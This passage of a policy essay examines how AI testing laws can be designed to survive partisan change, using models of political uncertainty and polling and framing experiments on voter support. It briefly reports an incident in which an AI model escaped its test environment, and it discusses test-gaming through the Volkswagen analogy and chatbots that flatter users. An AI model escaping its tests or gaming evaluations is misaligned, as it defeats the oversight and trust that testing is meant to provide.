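which is positive only if $p$ is above 60%. Two rivals who make the same forecast can't both expect to hold office more than 60% of the time, so at least one of them will oppose the bill. A fixed test that leaves nothing to the official is worth 2 to each side, whoever holds office.

| Share of the time that A holds office | Value of the power to A | Value of the power to B | Value of the fixed test to each |
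|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2.5 | −2.5 | 2 |
| 60% | 0 | −5 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.5 | −7.5 | 2 |
| 80% | 5 | −10 | 2 |

At 70%, A would rather have the power than the test. But if B can block the bill, A will probably settle for the test, since 2 is better than nothing. The result changes if the sides disagree about who will hold office. If each expects to hold it 70% of the time, both would choose the power, and at least one would come to regret it. A group that cares mainly about the next two years will also give more weight to whoever is in office now.

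These fears can determine what goes into a bill, even though real legislators don't put numbers on them. For example, the sponsors of the Kids Online Safety Act repeatedly narrowed it because each party worried about how the other would enforce it.

De Figueiredo's model adds repeated elections between the same rivals. Side A wins each election with probability $\gamma$. The winner carries out its own program and either cancels the rival's or leaves it running. A side earns 1 in a term when only its own program runs, 0 when only the rival's does, and $\beta$ when both do. Each side leaves its rival's program running until the rival cancels a program, and then retaliates whenever it can.

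Suppose A is in office. If it shows restraint, it earns $\beta$ every term. If it cancels B's program, it earns 1 now, but in the future it earns 1 only in the terms it wins. When each later term counts for a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, restraint pays if

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 1 + \frac{\delta\gamma}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \beta \ge 1-\delta(1-\gamma).$$

With $\delta$ at 0.9 and evenly matched sides, both hold back as long as $\beta$ is at least 0.55. If A wins 80% of elections, A holds back only if $\beta$ is at least 0.82, because B will seldom get the chance to retaliate. Uncertainty about elections therefore makes it easier for both sides to hold back in this model, whereas Moe treated it as a reason for each side to protect its programs from the other.

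The published version, de Figueiredo (2002), *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation*, limits this result to systems that, unlike Congress, have few *veto points*, or places where opponents can stop a bill. In those systems, only groups that usually lose elections will limit what officials can do, and they will do so only under rare conditions. Stronger groups prefer to keep their options open, as A does in the last two rows of the table. De Figueiredo illustrates the models with the histories of American radio regulation and tariffs, which are weak evidence for a general rule. *Strategic Delegation?*, a study of state legislators, notes that political scientists still disagree about how to measure electoral uncertainty or an agency's insulation.

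### What a fixed test costs

A test written into a statute protects each side from the other, but in a fast-moving field it may soon stop measuring anything useful. Suppose the test in the illustration brings each side a benefit of 3 a year and costs it 1. If advances in AI halve the benefit every year, it falls to 1.5 in the second year and 0.75 in the third, which is less than the cost. The two sides then have to agree on a new test, and they may no longer be as evenly matched.

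A company that knows the test can also prepare for it. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize when they were undergoing an official emissions test and cut their pollution only then. Changing the test without notice would make this harder, but whoever chose the changes would have the discretion that the rivals were trying to avoid.

No Child Left Behind, the 2001 school testing law, shows the risk of setting fixed rules and not updating them. Congress was due to renew the law in 2007 but did not agree on a replacement until 2015. Meanwhile, the law's fixed goal for 2014 drove states to seek waivers, and the Obama administration could set its own conditions for granting them. The rigid rule therefore gave the executive branch more discretion than a looser one might have.

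### Expiry dates, reviews and independent bodies

An expiry date can force legislators to reconsider a rule, but if the rule itself expires, it is easier to end. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many semiautomatic weapons for 10 years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Its opponents only had to block renewal, which a coalition can do without agreeing on anything else, rather than assemble a majority for repeal. The Hawley-Blumenthal testing program would likewise end after seven years unless Congress acted.

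When only the authority to spend money on a program expires, Congress often keeps paying. The National Taxpayers Union complains about this habit in *Reform Legislation Would Help Sunset Outdated Federal Programs*. The group campaigns for lower spending and has an interest in making the habit sound common, but No Child Left Behind did run this way for eight years. Such a deadline does the program little harm and puts little pressure on anyone to improve it.

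Scheduled review avoids a sudden ending, because the old rule stays in force until someone replaces it. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years. The agency has often been late, but the law lets citizens sue, and courts have repeatedly ordered it to finish. A review that courts can't enforce is easier to ignore. The bill that the National Taxpayers Union supports would create a bipartisan commission to examine federal agencies and programs, but the commission could only recommend what to do with them.

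The best evidence for handing the updates to an independent body comes from Lewis, who collected data on all administrative agencies created between 1946 and 1997. Agencies with some protection from the president lasted significantly longer than the rest. The protections included fixed terms for agency leaders, limits on how many could belong to one party, and exemption from White House budget review. Lewis argues that protected agencies last longer because they stay closer to what the typical member of Congress wants, which gives Congress less reason to close them.

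If that explanation is right, independence from the president would not save an AI testing agency that annoyed Congress. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on scientific questions for two decades. It also abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission that year. As a senator in 1938, Harry Truman had wanted the commission to regulate waterways too, so that transportation would be "no political football." Fixed terms protect officials only while courts stop presidents from firing them early.

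Legislators can instead fix some parts of a requirement and leave others open. For example, the school testing rules that survived in 2015 set which grades are tested and the form of the results, but let each state choose and update its own test. The weakness is that whoever chooses the test can choose an easy one.

### States and other countries

Most of this research is about the federal government, where a contested bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate. Most state legislatures can repeal a law by simple majority, and in most states one party controls both chambers and the governor's office. With $\delta$ still at 0.9, a party that wins 95% of elections would tolerate its rival's program only if $\beta$ were at least 0.955. The survival of a testing law in such a state probably depends on whether the ruling party stays interested. Colorado's Democrats, who controlled the state throughout,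 lost interest in their own AI law within two years. Congress can also override state laws.

Governors also issue orders, and state legislatures differ in how well they can restrain governors. Vanderbilt University's *When legislatures can and can't check executive powers* (2019) describes research by Thrower, which found that a legislature run by the other party restrains a president or governor only if it has the capacity to retaliate. A legislature that meets for a few months every other year may lack that capacity, so findings about presidents and Congress may apply better to states with full-time, well-staffed legislatures.

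In a parliamentary system with two main parties, the winner of an election can usually repeal whatever it likes. Moe and Michael Caldwell argued that detailed legal protections are of little use there. As Lewis summarizes their argument, politicians in these systems make policies last by delivering benefits early, spreading them widely and organizing the people who receive them. The argument fits the Netherlands less closely, because the members of its coalition governments can block one another. Even so, the victims' compensation is probably the most secure of the measures that followed the Dutch benefits scandal. A later government would find it very hard to take that money back, whereas the lower house's motion on human rights assessments was never binding.

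## How wording and messenger affect support for AI testing

A governing party is less likely to lose interest in an AI testing law if its own voters want one. In 2026, large majorities of Democrats and Republicans told pollsters they did. But pollsters describe a law in a sentence or two and rarely name the politicians behind it, while voters who follow a real debate hear competing arguments and learn which side their party has taken. Experiments give some idea of how much those arguments and party positions change people's answers.

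### What each party's voters want

The most direct question about testing comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute, which advocates stronger oversight of advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June through opt-in online panels, and 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release.

Other sponsors had less at stake in the answers. Balara (2026), in *Fox News Poll*, describes a May survey of 1,002 registered voters that a Democratic and a Republican firm ran jointly for the network. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, covers a September survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. Eom, Mackey and colleagues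 (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 with funding from the University of Wisconsin, its alumni research foundation, the Morgridge Institute and the John Templeton Foundation.

| Source | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Supports mandatory safety testing before release | 72% | 72% |
| Eom and colleagues | Considers AI very or extremely risky for society | 49% | 47% |
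| Balara | Puts protecting the public ahead of innovation | 83% | 77% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Says the government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
| Labow | Says AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |

The gap between the parties ranges from zero to 22 points, depending on the question. The two widest gaps are on questions about how things are going under a Republican president, and someone who admires Trump may hesitate to say that his government has done too little. The question about a future test doesn't require people to judge anyone. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 73% of Democrats but only 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. That 65-point gap was the smallest for any issue in the survey.

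Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but the parties were practically tied in 2025. In 2021, 37% of adults told Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, including 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats. The total rose to 52% in 2023 and was 50% in 2025. Pew's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of adults held the view in its title in February.

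Republicans and Democrats have grown further apart in their opinions of OpenAI. In the yearly ranking of corporate reputations that Axios (2026) publishes with the Harris Poll, a market research firm, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and by 2026 the gap was 12 points. Anthropic, which had quarreled with the Trump administration over military uses of its models, had a gap of only 1 point. A bill that voters see as an attack on OpenAI, or as a favor to it, would probably divide the parties more than a bill about testing in general, although people can like a company and still want someone to test its products.

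Democrats also want more AI regulation than Republicans do, though they trust the government less to carry it out. The Washington Times (2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI well. That gap may well reverse under a Democratic president.

### What changes when the question changes

The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The institute treats this as evidence that wording matters little, but the questions also described different policies. Support was highest when people chose between mandatory standards and no regulation. The description of the standards mentioned preventing biological weapons and keeping AI under human control, goals few people would oppose. National security testing of the most capable models had the least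 support, with more Republicans (65%) than Democrats (56%) in favor.

Two poll questions about data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, are more informative because both offered voters the option of banning a local data center. 57% preferred the ban when the alternative was a data center with no special AI rules, but 38% did when the alternative came with safety rules and job protections. Poll results therefore depend heavily on the alternative offered. Testing requirements will poll best against no regulation at all, but in Congress they often compete with a weaker bill.

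In a December 2025 experiment reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed 14,239 people in seven countries, about 2,000 of them American, pairs of invented AI policy proposals and asked which they preferred. The researchers randomly varied whether the aim was safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international, so that they could measure the effect of each feature separately. People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44% of the time. This 12-point gap was roughly four times as large as the effect of either of the other features.

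Left-right ideology made no difference to these choices. Americans preferred government control to company control, but across all seven countries people had no clear preference between the two for workplace AI. The proposals weren't attributed to any politician, so the experiment measured what people want before they hear their party's position.

Many people support limits on AI for reasons besides safety. In March 2024, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025, *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*) asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans to rate from 1 to 7 how important four qualities were when they chose an AI service.

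| Quality | Americans | Germans |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable information | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Measures against dangerous, illegal or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias and treat groups fairly | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Promotion of positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Americans rated avoiding bias almost as highly as safety. The difference was a tenth of a point, far smaller than the variation among individuals. They rated trying to improve society much lower. Supporters of the Democrats and of Germany's Green Party rated all four qualities higher than other people did. Everyone rated the same list, so the survey can't show which reason would change anyone's mind.

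### Jobs, children and a real accident

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI risks on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and messages about human extinction did worst in every demographic group. The researchers, who work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the campaign agency Blue State, want the public to press for regulation, so they had good reason to find out which messages work.

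They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay little attention to dangers they can't connect to their own lives. They also note that web searches for AI regulation stayed near zero until news reports in August 2025 linked chatbots to suicides. But people can agree about an issue without mobilizing around it. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 84% agreed that losing control of AI is a serious risk that Congress should address. Agree-or-disagree questions tend to exaggerate support, though probably not by enough to erase a majority that large.

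A real incident in the summer of 2026 made the more distant dangers of AI easier to explain. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to show researchers which lines they like. The July script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

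For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, in which an AI model escaped its test environment. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and conservatives now took the danger seriously. Engagious calls the effect "sizable" but gives no figure. The groups were small, there was no comparison group, and the script had changed in other ways between the rounds, so the incident may not explain all of the effect. Engagious names no sponsor in the report and presents its main finding as a "compelling narrative" in support of safety rules.

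Two other findings bear on how to write a bill. Because conservatives distrusted bureaucracy, they were more receptive to specific measures, such as federal risk tests or an off switch, than to "more regulation." Liberals also liked the specific measures, but some doubted that the government would enforce them competently. Both groups supported the measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for testing may not need to convince anyone that AI could destroy humanity.

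### Arguing from the listener's values

The psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer studied *moral reframing*, which means arguing for a policy from the listener's values instead of one's own. In one of their 2013 experiments, people read articles in favor of protecting the environment. One stressed the harm people do to nature, and another stressed filth and contamination, because earlier research suggested that conservatives care more about purity than liberals do. The usual gap between liberals and conservatives on the environment largely disappeared among those who read about contamination.

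People rarely appeal to their opponents' values on their own. In 2015 Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, and only 9% appealed to conservative values. When conservatives had to persuade liberals to make English the official language, only 8% appealed to liberal values. In other experiments in the same study, conservatives responded better to the argument that gay couples are proud and patriotic Americans than to an argument about equality. Liberals supported military spending more after reading that the armed forces help poor people and minorities get ahead.

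Later experiments have mostly supported the technique. Willer, Jan Voelkel and Joseph Mernyk published two in 2023, with 4,138 participants in total, in which conservatives supported a candidate with left-wing economic policies more if he defended them in terms of patriotism, family and tradition. Most such studies measure opinions minutes after people read one argument and no opposing ones, so the effects may be smaller in a real campaign.

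It can also be hard to predict which values will appeal to each side. In Feinberg and Willer's theory, conservatives care more about purity and the sacred, so the claim that AI is "dehumanizing" would seem likely to appeal to them. In the Engagious groups, it did well with both sides, but slightly better with liberals.

Moral arguments may also make compromise harder. In three experiments published in 2022, Rabia Kodapanakkal and colleagues studied opposition to crime surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Moral and practical arguments both persuaded people, but those who read the moral arguments came to see the issue more as a matter of right and wrong and were less willing to compromise. Practical arguments, such as those about the technology's cost, made people see it less that way. This is a serious drawback for a testing bill, which needs votes from legislators who disagree about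 who should run the tests. Moral arguments may help more with getting a bill onto the agenda than with settling its details.

### When a leader takes a side

A *party cue* is information about which politicians support or oppose a policy. In a 2003 study, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave students either a generous or a harsh welfare plan and told some of them which party supported it. Liberal students backed the harsh plan if they believed that Democrats did, and conservative students backed the generous plan if they believed that Republicans did. Both groups denied that the party's position had influenced them.

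Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope later took advantage of Trump's habit of taking both sides of an issue. They told some people that he supported the liberal position on a policy and others that he supported the conservative one. Republicans tended to move toward whichever position they heard was his.

Arguments can still persuade people who know that their party's leader disagrees. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested 48 messages on 24 issues with 4,531 people and told some of them that the leader of their own party, Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed with the message. The leaders' positions often moved opinions more than the arguments did, but the arguments worked about as well on people who had been told that their leader disagreed as on people who hadn't. Suppose 65% of Republicans support a testing law, a good argument adds 4 points, and Trump's opposition subtracts 10. Support would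 then be about 59%, compared with 55% if Republicans ignored the argument out of loyalty to Trump.

Trump's opposition had had no such visible effect by September 2026. He called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax on September 14, and an online survey of 1,007 likely voters began the next day. *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page summary of the results that names no sponsor, reports that 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation and 18% did the reverse. Only 42% of Republicans thought Trump put innovation first, while 28% thought he put safety first and 30% were unsure. So more than half either hadn't noticed the disagreement or didn't think there was one. While 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, only 40% approved of his AI policy, and most of the rest were unsure.

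Support could fall as more Republicans learn his position. YouGov (2026) found that the share of Republicans who thought AI was advancing too quickly fell from 66% around June 1 to 56% by late July, while the share of Democrats fell only from 71% to 68%. The Republican decline came before the hoax remark, and two polls are too few to establish a trend. Opinion on international coordination may better show what a settled party position looks like. Balara reports that six in ten Democrats want to coordinate AI rules with other countries and six in ten Republicans want the United States to act alone, which matches what their leaders have said about foreign policy for years.

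Events can also raise support for regulation among people whose party is out of power. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and about 500 more in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The share of Republican officials who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 43% to 68%, while the share of Democratic officials rose from 75% to 84%. Republican support rose more even though a Democrat was president and would have run any federal program.

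### Three descriptions of one test

A rule might require developers, before releasing a new chatbot, to let outside testers examine it and to publish the results. Supporters could present this rule as a matter of fairness, freedom from manipulation, or product safety. Their choice affects which officials claim responsibility for enforcing it and how those officials respond to a bad result.

| Description | What testers look for | Officials it invites | Likely remedies | Whom it may alienate |
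|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Worse treatment of some groups | Civil rights agencies, state attorneys general | Bias audits, lawsuits | Conservatives who object to equalizing group results |
| Freedom from manipulation | Hidden slant, flattery, designs that keep people hooked | The FTC, attorneys general, government purchasing offices | Published instructions, design limits, canceled contracts | Free speech groups, and the party out of power |
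| Product safety | Help with weapons, hacking, escape from human control | Technical agencies such as CAISI, and courts | Fixes before release, incident reports, recalls, damages | Opponents of federal approval, and people worried mainly about jobs or discrimination |

Fairness does well in surveys because people can define it for themselves. When Colorado's legislators had to define it, they covered unequal effects as well as unequal treatment, and the law did not survive. A narrower definition, such as giving equal help to a Republican and a Democrat who ask for the same thing, might appeal to conservatives but would disappoint civil rights groups that want to know who loses a job or a loan.

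A rule against manipulation could divide the two sides, even though neither wants a company to shape its opinions in secret. An official would have to decide when persuasion becomes manipulation, and a conservative official and a progressive one would probably investigate different chatbots. The children's online safety bill had the same problem. Supporters could reduce it by limiting the rule to behavior a tester can observe without judging an opinion, such as whether a chatbot hides its instructions or changes its answer to please the user.

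The evidence is strongest for presenting AI testing as a matter of product safety. Support for mandatory safety tests was identical in both parties in the AI Policy Institute survey, and safety had the largest effect in the experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg. A safety message also gives officials fewer opinions to police. However, the messages that mobilize people most are about jobs and children, and a test for biological weapons doesn't help a truck driver who fears losing work to driverless trucks. A campaign that recruits such people but delivers only a laboratory test may lose their support.

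Politicians can still give each audience its own reason to support the same law, which is how an incompletely theorized agreement works. It is safer to tailor the speeches than the law's text, because a future official could enforce a phrase added to please one side.

Nobody in these studies gave the three descriptions of one identical test to randomly chosen groups, and doing so properly would take a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ between two descriptions, when a share $p$ of people support the law, each group needs about

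$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

people. With $p$ at 0.7 and $d$ at 5 percentage points, that is about 1,300 Republicans for each description, or 3,900 for all three. The AI Policy Institute survey had about 339 Republicans in total, so it could easily have missed differences of that size.

### Whether the support is shallow

Skeptics can say that people answer these questions without having thought about them, or that their answers don't affect how they vote. The evidence on the first point is mixed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64 on AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 on local data centers. A correlation of 1 would mean that nobody's relative position had changed, and 0 would mean that the first answer didn't help predict the second. So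 people weren't answering at random, though many changed their minds.

Some of these opinions can shift quickly. The Rainey Center, a think tank, told voters that modern data centers recycle their water, and support for the centers rose by a net 31 points. A well-chosen fact, perhaps about the cost of testing or about China, may shift opinions about testing just as easily.

The second objection is stronger. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026), written for the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reports that 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority in September, more than double the share in December but far behind the cost of living and jobs. Just before the November election, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported the same order of concerns in an AP-NORC survey. Economic issues also ranked highest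 in NBC's exit polls, according to *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all* (Knox, 2026).

Data centers mattered to voters. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) carries an NPR analysis that found more than $45 million in campaign advertising from both parties mentioned them between January and early September. In CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), over half of voters called them a major factor, though not the most important one. Most opponents of data centers backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having one built nearby, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Opposition to data centers is also a poor measure of interest in testing, because someone can object to the noise and the electricity bills without caring what the computers are doing.

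Voters who do care about testing have had trouble telling which party to reward. In September, Labow found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. When voters had to pick one party in an April poll by Fox News (2026), 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. Legislators therefore risk few votes whether they support a testing bill or let it die, which gives companies and organized campaigners more influence over the outcome.

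Polls give legislators little help with the details. In the AI Policy Institute survey, voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones, 62% to 24%. But the 2026 Senate talks stalled over whether government experts or independent private testers should examine the models. A voter who doesn't want companies to set their own standards could reasonably support either.
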